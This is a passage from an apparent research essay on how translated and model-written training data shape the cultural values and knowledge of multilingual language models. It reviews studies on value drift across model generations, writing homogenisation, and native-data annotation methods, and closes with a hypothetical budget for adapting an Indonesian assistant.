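Agarwal and colleagues suspect that a small amount of translated tuning data can't offset pretraining text written mostly by Western internet users. The Arabic and Japanese results support this explanation for knowledge, but the best evidence for values is weaker. Krutrim-2's American lean fits the explanation, since a model can pick up Western views from its pretraining text even if it isn't built on another company's model. Confirming this would require Krutrim-2's training data to be public.

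The model a developer starts from also matters. Sarvam-M has nearly the same lean and knowledge of customs as Mistral 3.1, and Mistral, rather than Sarvam-M, came closest to India on the values map. Sarvam AI describes its work as post-training an open model, so most of what Sarvam-M learned came from Mistral's pretraining. The starting model can't explain Sarvam-M's loss on Indian etiquette, though, because Mistral did much better there.

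The evidence against translated tuning data is mostly indirect. If this data added American opinions, Airavata and Gajendra should lean further towards Americans than Llama 2 does, but they lean less. Even this comparison is hard to interpret, because the researchers used a version of Llama 2 already post-trained in English, while Indian developers often start from a version that has only been pretrained. Both sides of the comparison may therefore have been trained on English alignment data.

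More native tuning data might help, but Aya is a reason not to expect too much. Agarwal and colleagues describe its training data as genuinely multilingual, yet the model still leaned towards American opinion.

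## Does the loss grow when models write their successors' data?

Most of the experiments so far test how training data changes a single model. In practice, the trained model often writes data for the next one. EuroLLM's developers had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek write answers for its training set, and many leading laboratories train on the output of their own models. Suppose a teacher model gives a common Indonesian view less often than Indonesians do. The loss could stay the same size as later models copy it, or it could grow each time a model learns from the one before.

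### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 60 per cent of Indonesian speakers think an ageing parent should live with one of their children, but only 30 per cent of the teacher's Indonesian answers recommend it. A student trains on those answers, then writes the training data for the next model, and the process repeats for five generations.

If every model copies its data faithfully, the share stays at 30 per cent. The whole loss happened at the start, when the teacher wrote its answers.

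Now suppose each model exaggerates slightly, so that common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. A simple way to describe this uses the odds, which are the share of answers that recommend the view divided by the share that don't. At 30 per cent, the odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. If each generation multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 1.2, a share p becomes

a(p) = p^1.2 / (p^1.2 + (1 − p)^1.2)

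A share of 50 per cent stays the same, and any other share moves further from 50 with each generation. A share of 30 per cent falls to 26.6 per cent after one generation and about 11 per cent after five. The logarithm of its odds starts at −0.847 and is multiplied by 1.2 each generation, reaching −2.108 after five.

Finally, suppose the models still exaggerate, but developers make 20 per cent of each generation's data native, and 60 per cent of the native answers recommend the view. Then

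next share = 0.8 × a(p) + 0.2 × 0.6

The share is about 33 per cent after the first step (0.8 × 0.266 + 0.12) and about 44 per cent after five generations. Without the exaggeration, it would reach 50 per cent.

| Generation | Faithful copying | Exaggeration | Exaggeration, 20% native data | Faithful copying, 20% native data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 33% | 36% |
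| 2 | 30% | 23% | 36% | 41% |
| 3 | 30% | 19% | 39% | 45% |
| 4 | 30% | 15% | 41% | 48% |
| 5 | 30% | 11% | 44% | 50% |

Even with exaggeration, the view lost 19 points over the five generations, less than the 30 points it lost when the teacher wrote the first answers. Native data also doesn't restore the real mix of opinion if models exaggerate. Once the view's share passes 50 per cent, exaggeration pushes it up instead of down, and it eventually settles at about 76 per cent. The model would then underrepresent Indonesians who disagree with the majority.

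Faithful copying is less safe than the table suggests, because each generation learns from a limited sample. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) treat repeated training as a random walk and prove that, under mild conditions, the sample has to keep growing to prevent collapse, even if the copying is unbiased. In the example, if each generation saw only 100 answers on the subject, chance alone would typically move the share by about ten percentage points in five generations.

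### Do students copy or exaggerate?

*Value Drifts* gives the most direct evidence about a single generation. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on English demonstrations from either WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations, or Alpaca, which is model-written. They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

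The student models took on the stances in their training data. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and training on them raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 points. Most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca instead, where 67 per cent of the relevant examples were supportive, made it 15 points more supportive. The researchers link WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If they are right, the student picked up its teacher's tendency even though nobody chose the data for its opinions. The data percentages cover all topics and the model's changes cover only immigration, so comparing them can't show whether the student matched its data or overshot it.

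Preference training can exaggerate a model's existing leanings. The researchers had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then marked one side as better throughout. When the preferred side matched a model's existing lean, DPO raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points. When it was the opposite side, the model moved only part of the way towards it. DPO's signal is strongest for preferred answers that the model is already likely to give, so it strengthens an existing lean more easily than it reverses one. SimPO, a related method that doesn't use DPO's frozen copy of the model, raised support by only 15 points, and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, raised it hardly at all.

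According to the researchers, ordinary preference data had a weak effect because the better and worse answers in each pair usually took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone or style. This suggests that training a successor on typical demonstrations and preference pairs comes closer to copying the earlier model's values than to steadily exaggerating them. The exception would be if the model judging the answers consistently preferred one side of a moral question.

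*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes a stronger tendency towards the majority answer. In its example, 55 per cent of people surveyed about reducing income inequality favour a higher minimum wage and the rest split between three other policies. A model that gives the minimum wage 99 per cent probability has almost erased the other answers. The percentages are hypothetical, but the paper cites several studies in which RLHF and DPO made models' output less diverse. This is compatible with the finding that average stances barely moved, since a model's answers can become less varied while its average stance stays the same.

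In their party-opinion experiment, Liu, Xu and colleagues also found exaggeration after training on demonstrations, but mostly when models answered without reasoning first. The example's factor of 1.2 is therefore plausible for some training methods and too high for others.

### What happens over several rounds

*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the worked example. It measured gender bias. The researchers had a Llama model write short English biographies of people in six professions, such as nurse and software engineer. The prompts named no gender or culture. In each round, they trained the model on an equal mix of real and model-written biographies and used the resulting model for the next round.

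The model's salary recommendations rose for men and fell for women over the rounds. The researchers also had it choose a job candidate from eight names, one man and one woman from each of four cultures. It chose Arabic names steadily less often and Spanish names more often, though only the fall for Arabic names was statistically clear; the rise for Spanish names was borderline. This happened although the biographies weren't about culture and half of the data in every round was real.

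Part of the change may be general deterioration, because the model also became worse at identifying the professions of both men and women. In single-round tests, GPT-4o-mini and a small DeepSeek model became more favourable to women, while four Qwen models became less favourable. A model may strengthen whichever bias it already has, which won't always be the one critics expect.

A test of general knowledge might miss a growing cultural loss. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a model had to name people's professions from their biographies. When it was trained repeatedly on human-written text, the gap between its results for men and for women stayed between 11 and 13 points. When the training text was synthetic, the gap generally widened from round to round before the model's score on an academic test fell much.

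Repeated training on model-written data doesn't always increase a trait. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that toxicity fell over time in one set of models because the procedure for choosing words produced text less toxic than the training data. The title of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) uses the mathematical term for an operation that has no further effect when repeated. The outcome may also depend on the training data. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) investigates how the data's properties affect the outcome, and cites earlier work in which repeated fine-tuning amplified bias.

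Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, studied how style changes under repeated training. They retrained eight small models on a shared pool of texts the models had written. Each generation started from the original models, so only the text carried over. When all eight contributed equally, their use of 20 common English words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words over five generations, and all eight drifted in nearly the same direction. By one measure, the drift slowed from 83 units in the first five generations to 15 in the next five.

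To test whether a dominant teacher makes other models write like itself, Liu and Han let one model, Microsoft's Phi-2, write up to 90 per cent of the pool. The other models ended no closer to Phi-2's text than when all eight contributed equally, and at 90 per cent they drifted more slowly. This is mild evidence against the idea that the most widely used teacher turns every later model into a copy of itself.

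Human-written text slowed the drift but didn't reverse it. When it made up half of the pool, the models followed nearly the same path as a comparable group without it, and were about 1.7 generations behind that group after five generations. The worked example, in which even 20 per cent native data reverses the decline, may therefore be too optimistic. But the human text in this experiment was general web pages and books, not answers chosen to show a particular trait, and opinions may respond to human text differently than word choice does.

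Most such experiments replace the data in every generation. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), each model trained only on its predecessor's output, although the paper notes that real developers would also have the earlier data. Liu and Han cite work in which keeping the old data prevented a collapse in quality, and older sets such as Okapi's rankings do stay in use. In the example, keeping the older data would hold the share nearer to the teacher's 30 per cent, but it wouldn't restore the 60 per cent found among Indonesians. Data from several models may also help, since *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that more varied sources of synthetic data reduced the loss of diversity.

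### The missing languages

None of the multi-round retraining experiments above tested whether moral or political answers in different languages became more alike. The studies that cover several languages stop after one round or don't retrain a model. In one single-round experiment, Li and colleagues trained models on survey answers that a model had written while playing a person from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture, then tested the trained models on material from those cultures. Even small amounts of this data made the models worse at detecting insults and bias, while up to 20 per cent of it slightly improved their results on other tasks, such as finding hate speech. The model's survey answers also differed from real people's more for the Arabic and Chinese cultures than for the Portuguese and Spanish ones. These results don't show what values the trained models express.

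Choenni and colleagues measured values after training in several languages, but only for one round. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) had models revise their own translations for ten rounds in four translation directions. The models increasingly overrated their own work, which could also happen in pipelines where one model both translates and judges. But the study did not train any model on the revised translations.

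Languages with little text could lose more than English when models write their successors' data. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper without measurements of its own, argues that generated text more easily overwhelms a small stock of real text, and that the shortage pushes communities towards the same synthetic supplements. This reasoning fits the Wolof project, whose developers added machine-translated instructions because native text was scarce.

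### Do different models already give the same answers?

If models have been learning from one another for years, we might expect those from different companies to resemble each other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended English requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They measured similarity in meaning on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

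Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and contamination by synthetic text as possible causes, but they tested neither. Because they compared the models at only one point in time, their results also can't show whether the models are becoming more alike.

The amount of sameness is also disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to the same request are bound to be more alike than answers to unrelated ones. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs they compared had similarity scores above 0.8, even though the two answers in each pair expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Pairs from the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, but about 80 per cent of their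 own 750 answers about it still used the river metaphor.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the effect, mainly because nobody collected human answers to the same requests. Wu and Piper's study of story morals did include people, and most of the models varied less than the people did. For that task, there is fairly good evidence that models' answers are narrower, but neither study shows that training on other models' output caused this.

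### The route through people

Models can also affect later training data by changing what people write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write three short essays and an email to a boss, the same tasks as in the later study with 115 Indians. About half of each group received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

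Indian and American pieces on the same subject had an average similarity of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To see which group's writing had changed more, the researchers compared assisted writing from each country with unaided writing from the other. The suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to Americans' unaided style more than they brought Americans' writing closer to Indians', with standardised effects of 0.22 and 0.12, both small. The significance tests overstate the evidence for these results because they treat every pair of essays as a separate observation, although each writer appears in dozens of pairs.

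A second test measured how accurately a simple trained program could guess the writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent when the writers had suggestions. For the emails, which contain few names of foods or festivals, it fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55 per cent of the time in the assisted group, so the suggestions removed most of the signal from the emails. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, since the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

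The assisted essays lost cultural detail. One Indian writing about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with their family and lighting earthen lamps. An assisted essay mentioned "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could describe almost any holiday. The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas, yet the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas hardly changed, from 3 of 24 to 5 of 36. The suggestions had a clearer effect on how people described their customs than on which customs they chose. In the later study, an Indian model's suggestions did only slightly better.

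A model's writing suggestions may change people's opinions as well as their wording. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated model moved towards its views. If that happened widely, a model's answers could come to match a society's because the society had changed, and surveys would show better cultural alignment.

This route can affect later models only if the assisted text enters their training data. Some model-written text certainly does, such as the ChatGPT answers in WildChat. Liu and Han cite an industry study of 900,000 web pages first found in April 2025, in which a detector flagged 74.2 per cent as containing some AI-generated text. The study covered only English pages, and its figure depends on the detector and counts any page with even one generated passage.

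No study has measured how text that Indian writers produce with AI assistance affects the next model trained on it. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper on the Chinese language Hakka, suggests that standardised model text could also return to training data through teaching materials and public communication. It calls the connection between repeated model training and a community's own language use an open empirical question.

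If text written with an assistant does return to the training data, it could weaken the remedy in the worked example, because data that developers collect as native might already carry the model's influence. Suppose Indonesian writers use an assistant and recommend living with a child in 45 per cent of their answers instead of 60. If native data still makes up 20 per cent of the training data and models still exaggerate, the share of model answers recommending it would be about 31 per cent after five generations, rather than 44.

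## What can developers do instead of plain translation?

Native data can limit the loss from one model generation to the next, but it costs much more than translation, so developers have to choose which tasks to give to people. People can write the questions, choose between answers, or both. Developers can also avoid new human work by using web text, survey results or knowledge the model already has. Researchers have tried all of these approaches but have mostly measured cultural knowledge and safety, so there is less evidence about values.

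### Native questions and native judges

*CARE* assembled 3,490 cultural questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. About 2,500 came from existing collections written by native speakers, mainly Aya, after the researchers removed general questions such as how many hearts an octopus has. Only 457 of Aya's 14,210 Arabic items were about culture. Because the existing collections had few questions on social norms and everyday habits, native speakers wrote about 650 more, searching forum posts about culture shock for ideas. One question asks whether it is appropriate in China to call older people by their first names. Most of the remaining questions are hand translations from English benchmarks.

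Nine models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, answered every question, and native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it suited their culture. The researchers made preference pairs from the highest- and lowest-rated answers and trained four smaller models on them with DPO. They tested the results by having GPT-4o score the models' answers to 150 new questions per language, using human-approved answers as a reference. GPT-4o's scores had a 0.93 correlation with native speakers' ratings.

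The researchers also trained copies of the same models on two general preference sets. One was UltraFeedback, translated from English. The other was HelpSteer3, for which people wrote the prompts in Chinese and judged the answers, without focusing on culture. The table shows average scores on questions about Chinese culture.

| Model | Before | Translated, general (UltraFeedback) | Native, general (HelpSteer3) | Native, cultural (CARE) |
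|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.13 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.00 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 | 4.16 | 3.28 | 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 3.61 |

The cultural pairs beat the translated ones for all four models, but the native general pairs made three of the four worse than before. Using native pairs was therefore not enough to improve answers about Chinese culture, and the subject of the questions probably mattered more. In Arabic, where the translated set was three times as large, the cultural pairs led by only 0.1 to 0.2 points for three models and tied with the translated pairs for Llama. With 150 questions, gaps that small could be due to chance.

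Another experiment used the CARE questions without the human ratings. An automatic method made preference pairs from a model's own answers, scored with a translation model. Training on these pairs raised scores in nine of the twelve combinations of model and culture. Training on human ratings did better in nine of the twelve, though usually by a small margin. A team that can't afford native raters may therefore get part of the benefit from native questions alone.

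Preference training also can't make up for a model's limited knowledge of a place. Mistral hardly improved in any of the three languages. In Japanese, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 2.63 to 3.11 with the CARE pairs, while the Swallow version, which had further pretraining on Japanese text, scored 5.69 without them and 6.01 with them. This fits Takase and Honda's finding that knowledge of Japanese culture depends on how much Japanese text a model was trained on.

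The ratings are affordable at this scale. The Chinese and Arabic annotators earned $18 an hour. If rating the nine answers to each question takes ten minutes, 3,490 questions take about 580 hours and cost about $10,500, not counting the time to find and write the questions.

However, only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers gave the main ratings, although other native speakers agreed with them closely on a sample. The researchers also left out controversial topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are exaggerated, because people disagree about them. A typical question in the opinion category is whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and the reference answer is that some do and many don't. The scores therefore show how well a model describes a culture, but are weak evidence about whose values shape its advice.

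### Native questions and model-written answers

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) studied safety training, which teaches a model to handle harmful requests. People wrote the prompts, and models wrote and judged the answers. The researchers paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write about 900 harmful prompts per language, translate them into English and label each as a global or local harm.

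A global harm is one that people everywhere recognise, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. A local harm depends on a society's laws, history or language. Under the guidelines, asking how best to consume marijuana is local because many countries allow it, and calling a baby a little monkey is local because the phrase is affectionate in some languages and very offensive in Persian. Annotators found the distinction hard, and according to the guidelines many had already mislabelled prompts. About a third of the final 7,419 prompts are local, ranging from 19 per cent in Arabic to 49 per cent in Filipino.

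Aakanksha and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya model in six of the languages, leaving out Serbian and Filipino, which the model did not support. They took only 100 prompts per language, half of them local, and had Cohere's Command R+ write variations. Two models answered each prompt and GPT-4 picked the better answer, which produced 5,457 safety examples. They used the other native prompts for testing.

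To keep the model useful for ordinary requests, they also sampled 10,000 English examples from UltraFeedback and translated them into the other languages, keeping only the translation of the better answer. Command R+ then wrote a new answer directly in the target language, and GPT-4 chose between the two. It preferred the new answer in 80 per cent of the Spanish cases, 74 per cent of the French ones and 64 per cent of the Arabic ones, but only 43 per cent of the Hindi ones. In most of these languages, writing a new answer therefore seems to be an easy way to avoid translationese, although the questions still came from English speakers.

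In the main experiments, safety examples made up 15 per cent of the training data. The researchers first trained on the preferred answers as demonstrations and then applied DPO. They did this separately with safety examples covering only global harms, only local harms, or both. The table gives the percentage of answers to the native prompts that GPT-4 classified as harmful after training. Before training, the figures were about 26 per cent for local harms and 36 per cent for global ones.

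| Tested on | Trained on global harms | Trained on local harms | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local harms | 10.7% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| Global harms | 12.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

In this experiment, training on local harms alone worked best for handling both local and global harms. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that the model learns something about harm in general that carries over from one kind to the other, but they can't explain why local prompts worked better for this. The advantage was much smaller with demonstrations alone, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

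The results depend on GPT-4's judgments of harm, since it both chose the training answers and graded the test. Native speakers who checked a sample judged 30.5 per cent of the trained model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 flagged 14.4 per cent. For the original model, the figures were 56.7 and 30.8 per cent. Training reduced harmful answers by both measures, but a team that relied on GPT-4 would find about half as many as native speakers did. In French, local harms became more common after training, although harmful answers fell overall.

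The human work is cheap compared with CARE's. If an annotator needs ten minutes to write, translate and label a prompt, 900 prompts cost about $2,700 per language at CARE's rate of pay. But training on this mixture made the model a worse translator. Its average score for translating out of English fell from 32.3 to 25.7 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

### Giving people different answers to choose from

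Native raters can only choose among the answers they see. Suppose an Indonesian rater reads four answers to the question about the ageing mother, and all four tell the user to set limits. The rater can pick the clearest or the most polite, but can't record a preference for an answer that suggests the mother move in with the family.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a paper mostly by researchers at Meta, found that this is common. The study surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 of 60 everyday prompts in their own language and chose the best of four answers to each. For most prompts, two answers leaned towards opposite sides of a value dimension, a third was balanced and the fourth was an ordinary Llama answer. The two main dimensions ran from traditional to secular values and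 from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy). These were also the axes of the values map that Agarwal and colleagues used for the Indian models.

People within every country differed widely, and most leaned only slightly to one side. The researchers then gave 21 models the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, compared with only 41 per cent of the people surveyed. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

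Developers usually get several candidate answers by asking a model the same question repeatedly with some randomness. When the researchers did this four times per prompt, at least one answer expressed traditional values for only 15 per cent of prompts, and survival values for 30 per cent. Raising the randomness didn't reliably help. They then asked a model for all four answers at once with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." This raised the two figures to 60 and 53 per cent, even though the instruction named no particular value.

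To see whether the extra variety affected training, the researchers collected three sets of answers to prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset about values and controversial topics. The first set came from a single model answering each prompt repeatedly, the second from 21 different models, and the third from one model writing deliberately varied answers. A GPT-4o judge then chose the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained models on those choices.

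With the first two versions, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value about as often as the originals did. With the varied answers, they beat the originals in around 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Using a wider choice of models was therefore less effective than deliberately varying the answers.

These training runs used no human preferences, and the same judge that chose the training answers also graded the results. The judge agreed with people's labels 86 per cent of the time on tradition and 78 per cent on survival. The experiment shows that a model can learn a value once the data contains it, but not that the resulting answers suit Brazilians or Indians.

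The researchers used the same method to build Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. The first turn of each conversation had three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary Llama answer. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how a population divides, which a single vote per prompt would not show. The annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If each comparison took two minutes, pay alone would have been between about $218,000 and $700,000.

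The method is limited by what the model can write. An answer meant to express traditional values is still the model's version of them and may read like an outsider's description. Nearly half of the varied sets also contained no answer expressing survival values. Letting raters reject all the candidates and write their own answer would catch these gaps but cost more.

### Using what the model already knows

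A model may know more about a society than its answers in a given language show, as Han and colleagues found when steering recovered some local knowledge. In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) tried to make that knowledge permanently available without annotators. They had Llama 3.1 8B write questions about different countries from existing collections of cultural facts, then translated each question into the country's language with Google Translate. The model answered each question several times in English and several times in the local language.

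They treated the language with the more consistent answers as the more reliable one. To measure consistency, they compared every pair of answers in a language by meaning and averaged the similarity scores:

consistency = sum of the similarities of all pairs / number of pairs

Suppose three Indonesian answers have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while the English answers have 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages are 0.8 for Indonesian and 0.6 for English, so the method treats the Indonesian answers as more reliable. It takes the Indonesian answer most similar to the others and translates it into English to use as the correct answer. The model then trains on a short English dialogue in which it gives one of its earlier answers, criticises it and replaces it with the translated one. If the English answers are more consistent, the method transfers from English to Indonesian instead.

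The final training set had 5,007 of these dialogues and 1,668 general examples from Aya. Soegeng and colleagues tested the model on BLEnD's questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions.

| Questions about | English prompts, before → after | Local-language prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 regions | 53.6 → 58.9 | 45.7 → 45.9 |
| The 14 regions outside the UK and US | 49.7 → 55.4 | 40.7 → 40.5 |
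| Spain | 52.7 → 61.6 | 62.9 → 72.3 |
| Indonesia | 55.4 → 61.7 | 53.1 → 51.0 |
| China | 62.7 → 66.5 | 60.1 → 55.7 |
| Ethiopia | 40.7 → 44.7 | 4.2 → 1.7 |

Scores on English prompts rose for every region, by 5.4 points on average. Scores on local-language prompts hardly changed overall, and the small gain came from Britain and the United States, where the local language is English. Across the other 14 regions, the average fell slightly, with scores falling in nine and rising in five. The method therefore helped people who ask about Indonesia in English, but not Indonesians who ask in Indonesian.

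Soegeng and colleagues attribute the losses in languages such as Hausa and Assamese to a lack of training data. The training set had only one example each for Assam and West Java. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the model also lost 4.4 points on China, which had 883 examples. On a test of academic subjects in 15 languages, the model lost 1.4 points on average and 6.3 points in Arabic.

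When the researchers chose at random which answer to treat as correct, instead of choosing the consistent one, the average for English prompts still rose to 55.9. So about three of the five points gained came from choosing the consistent answer, and about two came from the rest of the procedure.

But a consistent answer can still be wrong. For example, a model that always gives the same stereotype about Ethiopia would pass this check. When English is the more consistent language, the method translates the English answer into the local language, which could spread an English default instead of correcting it. BLEnD's knowledge questions can't show whether that happens with advice.

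### Building larger cultural training sets

Pham, Li and colleagues (2025) made the 430,000 instructions in *CultureInstruct* from web pages instead of relying on a model's memory. They used keywords for 11 cultural topics to narrow 2.5 billion English documents to 12 million, then kept the 214,000 most similar to existing cultural datasets. GPT-4o wrote 15,400 sample questions and answers, which the researchers used to adapt a smaller model that writes exercises from a text. Given a passage on Vietnamese food, the adapted model might write a question about the cuisine's characteristic flavours. It wrote 1.5 million exercises, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and any that resembled the test questions.

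Pham and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the data improved several models on cultural tests. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 89.2 to 90.8 per cent on one knowledge test and outperformed GPT-4o. Part of these gains came from training on similar material, because the researchers also added other cultural datasets to the training data, including the training questions from one of the tests.

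The bigger limitation for advice is the range of subjects. Religion and history are the most common topics, and social life makes up only 4.35 per cent of the instructions. Pham and colleagues explain that material on social life is harder to collect from public web pages because people mostly write about it in personal posts. A set like this could teach a model a lot about temples and festivals but little about how siblings share the care of a parent. English pages may also describe a country from an outsider's perspective.

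Developers can train models on survey answers about values, and several projects have done so with the World Values Survey. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested whether this makes a model behave differently for different societies. For each model, they trained ten copies, each on survey answers from one culture, such as Korean, Turkish or Arab. They then had every copy judge whether social media posts in all ten languages were offensive. If the training works, the Korean copy should do best on Korean posts.

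Their distinctiveness score divides each copy's result on its own culture by the best result any copy achieved on that culture, then averages the ten ratios. For example, if the Korean copy scores 36 on Korean posts and the Turkish copy has the best score on them, 40, the Korean ratio is 36/40, or 0.9. A perfect score of 1 means every copy is the best judge of its own culture.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.76, and the copies often did better on other cultures than on their own. The survey training also made Llama less likely to give unusable replies, so any improvement could come from better instruction following. The average result on the posts fell slightly after training, from 30.0 to 28.0. Training on surveys alone can therefore blur the differences between cultures, even though the survey answers differ between countries.

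Adilazuarda and colleagues then added text that describes behaviour. Short scenes from NormAd raised distinctiveness from 0.76 to 0.89 for Llama, from 0.81 to 0.83 for Gemma and from 0.92 to 0.94 for Qwen. Wikipedia articles about each culture helped only Llama. Compared with the survey alone, using all three sources together didn't improve distinctiveness for Llama and lowered it for Gemma and Qwen.

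The NormAd scenes probably help because they show what people do in a situation. A survey number can show that family is very important to someone, but not whether they would ask a sibling to help with the rent. Still, the test covers only offensive language, and only Llama clearly improved, from 29.6 to 40.9, when the researchers added the scenes.

### Spending a fixed budget

A hypothetical team has $36,000 for annotation to adapt 20,000 English demonstrations for an Indonesian assistant. At CARE's rate of $18 an hour, that buys 2,000 hours. If people wrote every demonstration from scratch at 30 minutes each, the work would take 10,000 hours and cost $180,000, so the team has to concentrate its spending.

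Before spending anything, the team should check that its starting model knows enough about Indonesia. If the model scores as poorly as Mistral did on CARE, the team would do better to switch models or find more Indonesian text for pretraining.

Next, the team sorts the examples. A model can set aside mathematics and code, but it shouldn't decide which of the remaining 8,000 examples are cultural, because GPT-5.2 missed more than a third of the English questions that people considered cultural. Indonesian annotators read these prompts with their answers and sort them much as the Pakistani students did, adding a category for advice, opinions and etiquette. Suppose the team finds the same shares as the students did in Alpaca. About 1,500 examples then need localizing, and 100 are too tied to a foreign setting to adapt. Suppose another 2,000 contain advice or opinions. The remaining 16,400, including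 the mathematics and code, can go through machine translation.

| Work | Amount | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort examples by reading question and answer | 8,000 | 1.5 minutes | 200 |
| Check a sample of the machine translations | 1,000 | 3 minutes | 50 |
| Localize foreign laws, names, prices and institutions | 1,500 | 10 minutes | 250 |
| Commission new questions | 1,100 | 12 minutes | 220 |
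| Three raters choose among four answers to each advice question | 1,800 | 18 minutes in all | 540 |
| Write an answer where raters reject all four | 300 | 30 minutes | 150 |
| Test the finished model | 300 | 100 minutes in all | 500 |
| Train raters and resolve problems | | | 90 |

These times are guesses, but they suggest that much more of the money goes to rating the 1,800 advice questions (540 hours) than to checking the translated examples (50 hours), which make up more than four fifths of the data. The advice questions get more time because a foreign default is most likely to do harm there.

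The commissioned questions replace the 100 examples that can't be adapted and the 1,000 advice questions whose premise rarely fits Indonesian life. The team translates the other 1,000 advice questions but discards all 2,000 English answers. It holds back 300 of the new questions for the test, leaving 1,800 for training.

The CARE results suggest that developers should ask native speakers how families, neighbours and colleagues behave, and take facts about history or food from reference works. Native speakers could answer between 87 and 100 per cent of the questions about norms and everyday habits without looking anything up, but only 20 per cent of the Arabic questions about language and proverbs and 17 per cent of the Japanese questions about people, places and things. Web searches scored only 2.3 to 3.0 out of 10 on norms and habits. Developers should keep some foreign subjects, though,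 since Llama did best on Chinese and Arab questions when half of its cultural training pairs were about other countries.

Developers building an Indonesian dataset can have a model write four answers to each advice question directly in Indonesian, and instruct it to make the answers differ in values. The raters should come from different regions, ages and classes. The team should record every vote, because if a question is about a mother who needs care, and two raters would bring her home while one would hire help, both answers are evidence about Indonesians' values.

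The team then trains the model on the preferred answers as demonstrations before applying DPO. Aakanksha and colleagues found that this worked better than DPO alone. Judges preferred the resulting model to the original in 71 per cent of comparisons, compared with 48 per cent without the demonstrations. Liu, Xu and colleagues similarly found that demonstrations reversed a learned slant more easily than DPO did.

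The 2,000 English advice examples could undo some of this work through cross-lingual transfer. The team could leave them out of the training data, or train one copy of the model with them and one without to measure the effect.

### Checking the result

To find out whether the money made a difference, the team needs to train a second copy of the same starting model on a plain translation of all 20,000 examples. The two training runs should match as closely as possible in number of examples and learning rate, because Chen and colleagues found that the learning rate alone could close the gap between native and translated data.

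The 300 held-back questions should name no country, so that the model has to rely on its default. First, ten Indonesians who didn't work on the training data say what they would advise on each question. At five minutes per answer, this takes 250 hours. The team asks each copy of the model every question in several wordings, because AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models often change their answers when someone rephrases a question. It then compares how often each copy recommends each option with how often the Indonesians do.

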